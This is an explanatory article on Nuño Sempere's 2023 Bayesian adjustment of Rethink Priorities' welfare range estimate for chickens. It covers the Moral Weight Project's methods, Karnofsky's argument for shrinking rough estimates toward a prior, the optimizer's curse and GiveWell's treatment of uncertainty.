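# Bayesian adjustment of Rethink Priorities' welfare range estimates

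## What Rethink Priorities estimated, and what a Bayesian adjustment is

In January 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, published estimates of how intense the pleasures and pains of eleven farmed species can be, compared with those of humans. Its central figure for chickens was 0.332, about a third of the human level. The following month Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, combined that figure with his earlier opinion of how much chickens matter and arrived at an average of about 0.002. A Bayesian adjustment like this one replaces a published estimate with a combination of that estimate and what someone believed beforehand.

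The estimates come from the Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to October 2022. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project, and he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that its aim was to compare charities like the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with corporate campaigns for chickens. Donors had mostly avoided that comparison, or had based it on neuron counts or intuition.

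### From a welfare range to a cost-effectiveness estimate

Health economists measure the benefit of a bed net in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, and a year lived with an illness counts as a fraction of a DALY. Nobody measures hens' lives in DALYs, so the project needed a way to convert benefits to hens into DALYs.

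The main piece of the conversion is the welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a given time, expressed here as a fraction of the human range. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, a pig's range might run from a botched slaughter to full health on a farm sanctuary. For humans, the team set the top end at the average welfare of an average person in full health. They did not use the literal peak of what an individual can feel because, as Fischer told 80,000 Hours, nobody knows how to compare a person on MDMA with a chicken enjoying some corn.

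Converting welfare ranges into moral weights rests on two philosophical assumptions. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. An animal's moral weight is the factor that converts a benefit to that animal into an equivalent benefit to a human. If both assumptions hold, this weight depends only on how much welfare the animal can have. Over a whole life, that capacity is the welfare range times the lifespan. A donor comparing a better year for a hen with a healthy year for a person can leave out lifespan and use the welfare range as the moral weight.

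Rethink Priorities illustrated this with hens that move from cages to a cage-free barn. Suppose that chickens have 10% of the human welfare range and that both ranges are symmetrical around a neutral point. If humans run from −50 to 50, chickens run from −5 to 5. Suppose a caged hen is on average half as badly off as a hen can be, at −2.5, and a cage-free hen a quarter as badly off, at −1.25. The move then gains 1.25 points. One DALY averted is worth the whole positive half of the human range for a year, or 50 points. The reform therefore averts 1.25/50, or 0.025, DALYs per chicken per year, so sparing forty hens the cage for a year is worth as much as one year of healthy human life.

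The 10% was only for illustration. To avert one DALY, the reform would have to reach about twelve hens if the welfare range were 0.332, and two thousand if it were 0.002. The assumption that welfare is symmetric around zero also affects the DALYs averted, though not the welfare range itself. If the human scale stays the same but chickens run from −9 to 1, their range is still 10% of the human one, but a quarter of the negative part is now 2.25 points, and the same reform averts 0.045 DALYs per hen.

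The 0.332 compares intensities at a moment, and humans live much longer, so it doesn't make one person equal to three chickens. Someone who rejects unitarianism can discount animals' welfare by some further factor, although Rethink Priorities considers that position very hard to defend. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that rejecting hedonism would probably change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare on most other theories too.

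### How the team made the estimates

Because there is no agreed measure of how intense an animal's pain is, the team looked for traits that might correlate with intensity. It started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as flagging what matters, letting an animal compare different options on one scale, and helping it learn. It then listed over 90 traits relevant to those functions and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. The traits include parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop a previously rewarded behaviour and switch to another.

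Laura Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how these findings were turned into numbers. Reviewers gave each trait a verdict, and each verdict stood for a band of probability, such as 75 to 100 percent for "likely yes" and 25 to 50 percent for "lean no". A computer then ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations per species. Each simulation drew a probability at random from the band, used it to decide whether the animal had the trait, and added up the traits, counting those the team felt sure about five times as much as the others. Dividing the animal's total by the total for a human, who was assumed to have every trait, gave a welfare range.

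Nobody knows how to convert a count of traits into an intensity, so the team used several models. An animal with half of the human total gets 0.5 under a simple count, but only 0.125 under a model that cubes the totals. Eight models of this sort went into the final mixture with equal weight. A ninth set the welfare range equal to the animal's neuron count divided by the human neuron count.

The team made two further adjustments. The first was for the speed of experience. Some animals can see a light flicker at rates where humans see a steady glow, and they may fit more experience into each second. Jason Schukraft, who had studied the question for the organisation, estimated about a 70% chance that such differences in speed exist and matter morally, and about a 40% chance that flicker rates roughly track them. The team multiplied the two and gave the correction a weight of 28%. The second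 adjustment multiplied each welfare range by the probability that the animal is sentient, meaning able to feel anything good or bad. Duffy's median for that probability was 0.90 for chickens and 0.97 for pigs. Nobody had studied shrimp for this purpose, so the team used a figure meant for crabs, about 0.31.

The table shows Rethink Priorities' published results for three of the eleven species. The last column, from Duffy, gives the low end when the neuron model is left out.

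| Species | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile | 5th percentile without neuron counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.199 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.086 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.001 |

### Why the intervals are so wide

The interval for chickens covers a factor of more than 400, mostly because of one model, which is based on neuron counts. A chicken has about 0.24% as many neurons as a human, so this model puts its welfare range at 0.0024. The model has one-ninth of the weight, so about 11% of all draws for chickens are at 0.0024, and the 5th percentile falls among them. Without the model, the low end of the interval rises about fortyfold, while the median rises only from 0.327 to 0.368 in Duffy's calculation, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones. The published interval therefore reflects a cluster of trait-based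 results in the tenths and a small, separate cluster near zero, rather than a smooth spread of opinion around a third.

The high end of the estimates has other causes. One of the eight models is based on the assumption that animals with less ability to reason about their feelings have stronger ones, because thought doesn't weaken them, and some of its estimates are very high. The flicker correction also raises the estimates for some species. This is how shrimp can have a median of 0.031 and a 95th percentile above the human level.

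Duffy warns that the intervals, though wide, express the team's uncertainty given its method, not its uncertainty about the method. Vasco Grilo shows why that matters in the forum post *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025). One of the models counts 37 equally important traits related to pleasure and pain. A single verdict of "likely no", which the simulations treat as a 12.5% chance on average that the animal has the trait, gives a sentient animal an average score of at least 0.125/37, or 0.0034, even if it certainly lacks the other 36. For a shrimp, that is more than three thousand times the figure based on neurons. Grilo concludes that the method is bound to give results relatively close to 1. Fischer disagrees because he doesn't consider a few orders of magnitude below 1 to be close to 1, and adds that the team never meant the models for very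 simple organisms. Neither objection changes the arithmetic, which makes it hard for a model that counts traits to produce a tiny number.

Gaps in the evidence, by contrast, lower the estimates, because the simulations treated an animal as lacking any trait on which reviewers found no research. But the literature contains few outright negative findings, and Rethink Priorities accepts that this could make its figures too high. It thought a discount of 25 to 50 percent might be reasonable for that reason, but not one of 90 percent.

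### What the team believes, and what it revised

Rethink Priorities called the numbers in the table placeholders, though the best ones available, and gave its overall judgments separately. These judgments assume that hedonism is true and that the animals are sentient. The team had a credence (subjective probability) of 0.7 that none of the pigs, chickens, carp and salmon has a welfare range more than double that of any other. It had a credence of 0.65 that the ranges of these vertebrates and of humans are within a factor of ten of one another, and 0.6 that the ranges of the invertebrates, from octopuses to silkworms, are within a factor of a hundred of those of the vertebrate animals. The first judgment fits badly with the table, where pigs score nine times as high as salmon. The team suspected that the low scores for fish were largely due to a lack of research.

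*Weighing animal welfare* (Bob Fischer, 2024, Oxford University Press) includes a chapter of newer estimates, based on three models instead of nine. The team gave 60% credence to a simple additive model, 30% to a neurophysiological model and 10% to an equality model, on which all sentient animals have the same welfare range as humans. In 2023 the team had left out the equality model because critics could accuse the team of biasing the results in favour of animals. At 10% credence, the equality model alone adds 0.1 to an animal's average welfare range, before any discount for the chance that the animal isn't sentient.

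In *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Grilo quotes the book's averages as 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. Duffy's earlier averages for the same four were 0.484, 0.326, 0.175 and 0.044, so the average fell a little for pigs and rose by just under a quarter for chickens and about two thirds for the flies. Comparing the book's averages with the 2023 medians instead would make some of the increases look much larger, more than fivefold for the flies. For shrimp, readers of the book have reported two different figures, 0.27 and 0.08, one above and one below the earlier average of 0.19.

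Fischer wrote in a 2025 comment on Grilo's post that the team now stands behind "really just what we published in the book". He added that the team is sceptical of the precise numbers and has long encouraged people to look at the orders of magnitude. His page for *Weighing Animal Welfare* describes the results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". The team has therefore replaced the 0.332 that Sempere adjusted, although the new figure for chickens is close to it.

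### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing one's mind by the right amount. It needs two things. The prior is the set of probabilities assigned to the possible values of a quantity before seeing a given estimate. The likelihood is how probable that estimate would be if a given value were the true one. Multiply the two for every possible value, divide by the total so that the results add up to one, and the outcome is the posterior, the probabilities after the update. For a value *v* and an estimate *e*:

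P(*v* | *e*) = P(*e* | *v*) × P(*v*) / P(*e*)

Here P(*e*) is the total just mentioned: the sum of P(*e* | *v*) × P(*v*) over all the possible values.

Suppose a hiker glances at a map and thinks a trail is 5, 10 or 20 km long, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so her average is 8.5 km. A stranger then tells her it is 20 km. Strangers are often wrong, and she thinks one would say "20" with probability 0.1 if the trail were 5 km, 0.2 if it were 10 km and 0.7 if it were 20 km.

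| True length | Prior | Likelihood of "20 km" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 km | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 20 km | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Her new average is 12.25 km, less than halfway from her old average to the stranger's figure. How far she should move depends on the estimate error, which is the spread of possible differences between an estimate and the true value. If a surveyor had given her the same figure, with likelihoods of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.95, her new average would have been about 18.6 km.

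The Moral Weight Project already included a similar adjustment, but only for the probability of sentience. Duffy started with the probabilities that three researchers gave in 2019, then raised or lowered them depending on whether an animal showed more or fewer of the relevant traits than unconscious processes in humans do. This raised the average for chickens from 0.817 to 0.876. The project did not start from a prior like this when it estimated welfare ranges conditional on sentience.

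The prior and the estimate have to be about the same quantity. If the hiker's opinion had been about the straight-line distance, combining it with the stranger's figure for the path would not have given her either distance. Sempere's prior was about relative value, meaning how much, all things considered, a moment of an animal's experience counts compared with a moment of a human's. A person who rejects unitarianism can believe that a chicken's worst pain is a third as intense as a human's and still hold that it counts for a hundredth as much.

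## Karnofsky's argument for pulling rough estimates toward a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for combining a published estimate with a prior in a blog post, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The post predates the Moral Weight Project and was not about animals. Karnofsky was arguing with donors who multiplied a string of guesses together to estimate the good done per dollar, then gave to whichever charity had the highest figure. These donors often added a margin for safety, reasoning that even if the charity wasted three quarters of its money, a quarter of a huge benefit would still be excellent.

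### Why an unbiased estimate can mislead

These donors admitted that their estimates were rough but considered them unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that an unbiased estimate is not the same as an expected value, which is the average of the possible true values, weighted by their probability given everything the donor knows. Repeated unbiased estimates of one charity would average out to its true value, but the donor has only one estimate and wants to infer the true value from it. If most charities are ordinary and the estimates are noisy, many charities with spectacular estimates will be ordinary ones that were overestimated.

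She also has evidence that didn't go into the estimate. Karnofsky included even the few actions whose results she has seen in her own life, because they give her some idea of how much good an action usually does. As with the hiker and the stranger, a rougher estimate should change her view less. Karnofsky gave the example of someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and who guesses wildly that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If this person ranked the two actions by the estimates alone, they would have to let the child drown and fund the research.

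His cleanest example was a choice between two restaurants. A new one has 3 online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, although its average is lower. Karnofsky didn't know how the review site Yelp handled such cases, but the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate published its formula:

score = (*v* × *R* + *m* × *C*) / (*v* + *m*)

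Here *v* is the number of reviews, *R* is their average, and *C* is the average for all beers on the site, which was then 3.66. The site set *m* at 10, which has the same effect as adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. With the same *m* and *C*, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70. Even one imaginary review would put the older restaurant ahead, at 4.74 against 4.67.

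Karnofsky pointed out two weaknesses in the analogy. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing 10 instead of 1 or 100, and he recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number. The site also knows how good its average beer is, whereas nobody knows how much good the average charity does per dollar, or even which average to use. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, health charities or all altruistic spending.

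### The formula for a normal prior

Charity estimates have no review count to show how reliable they are, so Karnofsky used the spread of the estimate error instead. Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics in a short note for GiveWell. Suppose that the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the estimate *e* has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The posterior is then another bell curve, with

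posterior mean = (μ/σ² + *e*/*s*²) / (1/σ² + 1/*s*²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/σ² + 1/*s*²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. In Amodei's example, men's heights have a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3. Someone measures two men with an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 30 inches. The instrument gives 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. The formula adjusts these to 69.3 and 68.5, so the fivefold difference between the measurements almost disappears.

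Karnofsky illustrated the formula with an estimate of 10 and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The units are standard deviations of the prior, and zero represents an average action rather than a useless one.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

Karnofsky remarked that an estimate has practically no effect once zero lies within one standard deviation of it. This is true of an estimate of 10 with an error of 10, but not in general. An estimate of 1 with an error of 1 is also one standard deviation from zero, yet it moves the mean from 0 to 0.5.

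The values of charities probably differ by multiples more than by fixed amounts, so Amodei's note applies the formula to the logarithms of those values. If a typical charity has a value of 1, another is estimated at 100, and the donor is equally unsure of both figures on the logarithmic scale, her posterior median is 10.

### When a bigger claim counts for less

Karnofsky also used the formula on a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. He can name a number large enough for the expected harm to outweigh the $10, however small the chance that he is telling the truth. Discounting his claim by 99.99% doesn't help, because he can name a number a million times larger.

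Karnofsky's solution was to suppose that the estimate is *X* and that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*, so that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula gives

posterior mean = (*X*/*X*²) / (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X* / (*X*² + 1)

This is 0.5 when *X* is 1, about 0.1 when *X* is 10, and about 0.01 when *X* is 100. When *X* is above 1, the more the mugger threatens, the less his threat should count.

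The posterior mean falls only because the error grows with the estimate. If the error stays at 10, the posterior mean is *X*/101, which rises from about 0.1 to 1 to 10 as the estimate goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. As long as the error is normal and its size doesn't depend on the value being estimated, a higher estimate always means a higher posterior mean, whatever the shape of the prior.

In a follow-up that November, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky considered several independent, equally rough estimates that agree on *X*. With *K* of them, the error shrinks to *X*/√*K*, and the highest possible posterior mean is √*K*/2. One estimate can therefore raise a charity to at most 0.5, four to 1, and sixteen to 2. He concluded that when information is poor, checking a charity from many angles helps more than refining one calculation. He also warned that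 formal estimates of the same thing are rarely independent, since they tend to share data and assumptions. Rethink Priorities' eight trait-based models have this problem because they all use the same reviewers' verdicts.

### Does scaling the error count suspicion twice?

Several readers of the follow-up disliked the assumption that the error equals the estimate. Ron Noble noted that under this assumption, the more likely a charity is to be the best ever, the more likely it is to be the worst ever. Going by the estimate alone, a charity has about a 2% chance of being more than one standard deviation below average if its estimate is 1, and about a 16% chance if its estimate is 100. The philosopher Toby Ord accepted that the error should grow with the estimate but doubted that it should grow so fast. For an estimate of *X*, he suggested an error of *X*/2 or the square root of *X*. With *X*/2,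 the posterior mean still peaks and then falls, but the peak is 1 instead of 0.5. With the square root, the posterior mean becomes *X*/(*X* + 1), which keeps rising toward 1.

Others objected that the prior already makes very high values improbable, so that adding extra error to high estimates counts the same suspicion twice.

Karnofsky answered that his assumption keeps constant the 16% chance that the right figure is zero or less, and that this seemed reasonable for back-of-the-envelope work. If he had calculated that bed nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake at once. He conceded that the assumption couldn't be exactly right, since it makes estimates near zero look extremely precise. He called the model an illustration of his views, not a proof.

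One can defend his instinct about the bed nets without counting anything twice. Suppose the donor believes from the start that nine calculations in ten are sound, with an error of 1, and that one in ten contains a blunder, with an error of 100. With the same prior as before, an estimate of 2 gives a posterior mean of about 1, and an estimate of 4 gives about 1.8. An estimate of 10 gives about 0.001, because a blunder is a far better explanation than a charity that good. If the error were certain to be 1, the same estimate would give 5, as in the table above, which is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the estimate. So a very high estimate can be evidence that it is unreliable, provided that blunders are more common than true values of that size.

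### Shulman's objection to the normal prior

Whether true values of that size are rarer than blunders depends on the tail of the prior, and the researcher Carl Shulman criticized the argument on this point. Under a normal distribution, a value more than four standard deviations above the mean has a probability of one in tens of thousands, and one more than seven above has a probability of one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones. Someone who held a normal prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or Norman Borlaug's work on high-yield crops did much more good than usual, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be the more likely explanation.

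Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved is unreasonable. He had used one to keep the illustration simple, and he thought a lognormal prior, which is a normal prior over the logarithm, was quite defensible. Shulman considered even that too narrow, because its tail makes enormous benefits so improbable that anyone who held it could conclude without evidence that humanity will never build a large and lasting civilisation. The prospect of such a civilisation would make some ways of preventing extinction immensely valuable, which the prior all but rules out. Ord agreed that the tail was too thin, and added that a lognormal prior gives no probability to charities doing harm.

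Shulman later clarified that he accepted combining a prior with evidence. He objected that the example priors were too narrow even for Karnofsky, since Karnofsky would surely believe in space colonisation if he lived to see it. Karnofsky thought the argument would hold under most other priors. He suggested that it depends on whether the probability of having an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises, though he said he had not proved this.

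Shulman's examples show that a normal prior is the wrong description of charities, but they don't refute the weighted average as a method. They also show how much the result depends on the prior's tails, which are hard to check. Two people whose priors have the same average but different tails can agree about ordinary estimates and disagree completely about a surprising one.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a dialogue by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, examines how much protection an allowance for error gives. Pascal meets two kinds of mugger equally often, one with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other with a 10⁻²⁰ chance. He can't tell them apart, so whichever kind he thinks he is facing, he should use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. That halves the higher estimate but multiplies the lower one by about 5,000. Adjusting for error therefore also raises surprisingly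 low estimates, just as Amodei's formula raised Bob's height from 20 inches to 68.5. Russell puts the error in the probability, where Karnofsky put it in the value of the whole action, and finds that the discount on any given estimate is finite, so a mugger can always overcome it by promising more.

### Karnofsky's preference for intuition

Although he published a formula, Karnofsky didn't recommend that donors use it. He thought they could rarely make the adjustment reasonably by explicit calculation, because they would have to put numbers on both the prior and the error. He believed his mind drew on a great deal of experience from many kinds of cases, and that a formal prior containing only what he could name and justify would often be less accurate than his gut feeling. He preferred to state an intuition openly as an intuition and let others challenge it, though he admitted that going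 with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

He was just as critical of two shortcuts. Some people said their prior was so weak that they could take rough estimates more or less literally, and he replied that everyone knows something about what actions usually achieve. Others multiplied their estimates by 10% or 1% to be cautious, without asking whether the discount fitted how strong the prior was, how rough the estimate was and how far apart the two were. He was open to a well-done formal adjustment but had never seen one in the many estimates relevant to giving that he had examined. Anyone who computes a posterior from an explicit prior, as Sempere did for chickens, therefore uses Karnofsky's mathematics but does not follow his advice.

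### The optimizer's curse

Choosing between options creates another reason to lower high estimates. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives an example in which several options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of three estimates will be about 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty will be around 2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is usually too high because choosing it favors options with positive errors. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006 and proposed combining each estimate with a prior before choosing.

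Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that the curse doesn't mean the optimizer chooses badly. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, shrinking them lowers the chooser's expectations but leaves the order unchanged. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined ten boxes of coins with estimates written on them. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but random errors make their labels range from 36 to 60. A person who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than she would have from the accurately labelled box.

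Karnofsky's argument applies even to a donor with a single estimate, so it doesn't depend on this kind of selection. The remedy is the same, and the numbers it requires are just as hard to find. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic where people understand the uncertainty poorly, which is also where the curse is most harmful.

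### How GiveWell treats uncertainty now

In 2022 Noah Haber won one of the two top prizes in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, with an essay on how GiveWell handles uncertainty. Haber wanted GiveWell to specify a distribution for every input, simulate the results and rank programmes by a low percentile, such as the 20th, so that programmes would no longer rank highly because their estimates were too high by chance. Sempere made a related case in *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact* (2022), which suggests that an explicit correction for the optimizer's curse might have reduced an earlier error in GiveWell's estimate for deworming.

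GiveWell replied in December 2023 with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It agreed that the theoretical answer to the optimizer's curse is to combine noisy data with a prior, but said it mostly did this already by adjusting the inputs to its models. For example, one trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems too large given the modest effects on schooling. It adjusts the results of the preventive malaria medicine trials very little.

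GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs instead of the final figure, since its staff have a better sense of what deworming could plausibly do to someone's income than of how cost-effective it could plausibly be. It doesn't write down a prior distribution and update it for every input, because that would take a lot of time, would still be subjective, and would require software that many readers couldn't follow. Ranking programmes by their 20th-percentile estimates as well would penalise the uncertain ones a second time.

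GiveWell acknowledges that it can't tell whether its adjustments bring it closer to the truth, because it almost never observes the true values. It also found that it had taken some noisy data at face value, such as tests of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. Different analysts may also apply informal adjustments inconsistently. In GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities*, staff reported that they had paid too little attention to inconsistencies between models. For example, they assumed that for each death prevented directly, malaria programmes prevent 0.75 more indirectly, while water chlorination prevents more than 2. The blog post *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues instead that distributions for all the inputs would allow explicit Bayesian adjustments of the final estimates.

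GiveWell still takes the informal approach. It calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and advises readers not to take them literally, though they remain the most important input into its grants (GiveWell, 2026). It uses them mainly to judge whether a programme clears a minimum, which since May 2026 has been six times the good done by giving the same money to people in poverty. When choosing among programmes with similar estimates, it relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record.

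## How Sempere adjusted the estimate for chickens

Nuño Sempere published *A Bayesian Adjustment to Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* on his website on 19 February 2023. He announced it the same day on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, in a comment on Fischer's post *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (2023), which had presented the estimates. He warned in the comment that he was "basically ignoring all nuance".

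Sempere opens with an apparition of E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who championed Bayesian probability, and then looks for a prior, a likelihood and a posterior. He doesn't mention Karnofsky, but his method is similar, except that he didn't use a bell curve for the error. His model is closer to that of the donor who suspects that some calculations are sound and others contain a blunder.

Sempere admitted to taking shortcuts. He used a long list of separate values instead of a continuous curve, which simplifies the mathematics and hardly affects the answer. He also used only the central figure of 0.332 and ignored the interval around it, which he felt bad about because he had been urging other people to use distributions.

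The last and most important shortcut was to treat the 0.332 as a relative value, although Sempere knew it was a welfare range and called his own reading wrong. Even someone who accepts hedonism and unitarianism would still have to ask how much of its range a chicken actually experiences, for example how bad a hen on a factory farm feels compared with the worst she could feel. Because of these shortcuts, Sempere called the result an illustration, told readers not to take it literally, and advised funders facing important decisions to commission a complete version.

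### The prior

Sempere asked himself how much he minds a chicken's suffering compared with how much he values a human's contentment, moment for moment. He assigned a 40% probability to not caring about chickens' suffering at all, and the other 60% to a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from 1/5000 to 1/100. That distribution has a median of about 0.0014 and an average of about 0.0029. Including the 40% at zero lowers the average relative value to 0.00172.

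This is a confident prior, as Sempere acknowledged. He said he was 97.5% sure that a moment of a chicken's experience is worth less than a hundredth of a human's, although the prior he used puts 97% of its probability below that value.

The comparison is between suffering and contentment. In a comment on Fischer's post, Michael St. Jules suggested splitting it into two ratios, one comparing the best human flourishing with the worst human suffering, and the other comparing that suffering with the worst a chicken can undergo. Sempere could then have put a prior on each ratio and updated them jointly. He liked the idea but thought it would take a fair amount of work, and preferred to wait until Rethink Priorities released relative values for actual humans and animals.

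Sempere didn't give such low numbers to every animal. In *Relative values for animal suffering and ACE Top Charities* (May 2023), he valued a happy year for a cow at 0.05 to 0.3 of a healthy human year, and a year of torture for a cow at minus 0.1 to minus 2. He described these figures as purely subjective and rated the whole set at one star out of five at most. The post did not redo the Bayesian adjustment, and these figures are for cows rather than chickens. Still, he thought a year of torture for a cow could outweigh a healthy human year, so he does not seem to hold that animals in general barely count.

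### The likelihood of an estimate of 0.332

Sempere divided the range from 0 to 1 into 50,000 evenly spaced values. For each value *x*, he needed the probability that Rethink Priorities would report *h* = 0.332 if *x* were the true relative value. This depends on whether the research went wrong, which he called *W*:

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h* | *x*, *W*) × P(*W*) + P(*h* | *x*, not *W*) × (1 − P(*W*))

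He set P(*W*) at 50%. The subject is tricky and the project has many parts, but he considered Rethink Priorities generally competent. The 50% was supposed to be his opinion before he saw the results, and he noted that he should ideally have recorded it in advance.

Sempere assumed that if the research went wrong, it was equally likely to produce any of the 50,000 values, and that if it went right, it was equally likely to produce any value within a factor of ten of the truth.

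If the true value is 0.001, sound research could produce any estimate from 0.0001 to 0.01, so only an error could produce 0.332. The probability of an error producing that value is 0.5 × 1/50,000, or 1 in 100,000. If the true value is 0.034, sound research could produce any estimate from 0.0034 to 0.34. About 16,800 of the values fall in that range, so sound research adds 0.5 × 1/16,800, or about 3 in 100,000, to the probability from error. The table gives the results for other true values.

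| True relative value | What sound research could report | Chance of reporting 0.332, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.034 | 0.0034 to 0.34 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.332 | 0.033 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 2.1 |

Oddly, a report of 0.332 in the table supports a true value of 0.034 twice as strongly as it supports a true value of 0.332. This happens because the possible values are evenly spaced on a linear scale, so fewer of them fall within a factor of ten of a small true value, and each gets a larger share of the probability. Sempere noticed the sudden jump at 0.0332, a tenth of the estimate, and said that a smoother function would have avoided it, but he didn't think the jump mattered much.

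### The result

For P(*h*), the overall probability of a report of 0.332, Sempere got 1.005309 in 100,000. The table shows how the update changed his opinions.

| | Before the estimate | After the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average relative value | 0.00172 | 0.00196 |
| Probability that the value is zero | 40% | 39.8% |
| Probability that the research went wrong | 50% | 99.5% |

An estimate almost two hundred times his prior average raised that average by only about 14%, but his opinion of the research changed dramatically. Sempere explained that he meant "wrong" as a description of his own values, and that the research might well be right given its philosophical assumptions. He added that it ought to come out as wrong, since he had deliberately read welfare ranges as something they are not. The 99.5% therefore doesn't measure how reliable the Moral Weight Project is.

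Sempere's printed derivation of the 99.5% contains two slips. He needed the probability that the research went wrong given both the report and a particular true value, which is

P(*W* | *h*, *x*) = P(*W*) × P(*h* | *x*, *W*) / P(*h* | *x*)

Sempere wrote P(*h*) as the denominator instead of P(*h* | *x*). He then averaged the result over the prior when he should have used the posterior. With P(*h*) as the denominator, the probability of error is 99.5% whatever the true value is. With P(*h* | *x*), it is 100% for true values below 0.0332, about 25% just above that point, and about 49% at 0.332.

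The slips cancel. The posterior probability of *x* is P(*x*) × P(*h* | *x*) / P(*h*), so when it multiplies the correct expression, P(*h* | *x*) drops out and P(*h*) takes its place. Both routes lead to

P(*W* | *h*) = 0.5 × (1/50,000) / 0.00001005309 = 0.9947

and the published figure is right.

### Why the average hardly moved

Only about 0.24% of Sempere's prior probability is on values above 0.0332. If the true value is lower, the estimate of 0.332 can only be a mistake, and Sempere assumed that mistakes are equally likely whatever the true value is. The estimate therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of lower values such as 0, 0.001 and 0.01. It only shifts a little probability from them to the values above 0.0332.

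The update can't raise the probability of those higher values much either, because the table of likelihoods shows that none of them has a likelihood more than about four times that of the low values. Their total probability rises from 0.24% to about 0.77%, which accounts for the whole increase in the average.

A lower estimate would have changed Sempere's own estimate more. If Rethink Priorities had reported 0.03 for chickens, true values from 0.003 upward could have produced that figure without any error, and Sempere's prior gives those values a probability of about 16%. Repeating his calculation with 0.03 gives an average of more than 0.004, over twice what he got from 0.332, and the probability that the research went wrong falls from 50% to about 25%. A lower estimate can also have more effect in Karnofsky's treatment of Pascal's mugger, but that is because the error grows with the estimate,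 whereas Sempere allowed for research that fails completely.

### How much depends on the inputs

Sempere didn't publish results for other inputs, but his stated assumptions are enough to compute them. The next table keeps his prior and varies only the initial chance that the research went wrong.

| Initial chance of error | Average relative value afterwards | Chance of error afterwards | Probability of zero afterwards |
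|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0020 | 99.5% | 39.8% |
| 10% | 0.0038 | 95% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.017 | 66% | 26% |
| 0% | 0.046 | 0% | 0% |

A reader with the same prior but much more trust in the research would still end up close to Sempere. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the research is sound ends up 95% sure that it isn't, with an average of 0.0038. Even for someone who starts out 99% sure, error remains the more likely explanation. The average exceeds 0.04 only if the reader rules out error almost entirely. Even then, it is only about a seventh of Rethink Priorities' estimate, because the prior falls so steeply that most of the remaining probability is not far above 0.0332.

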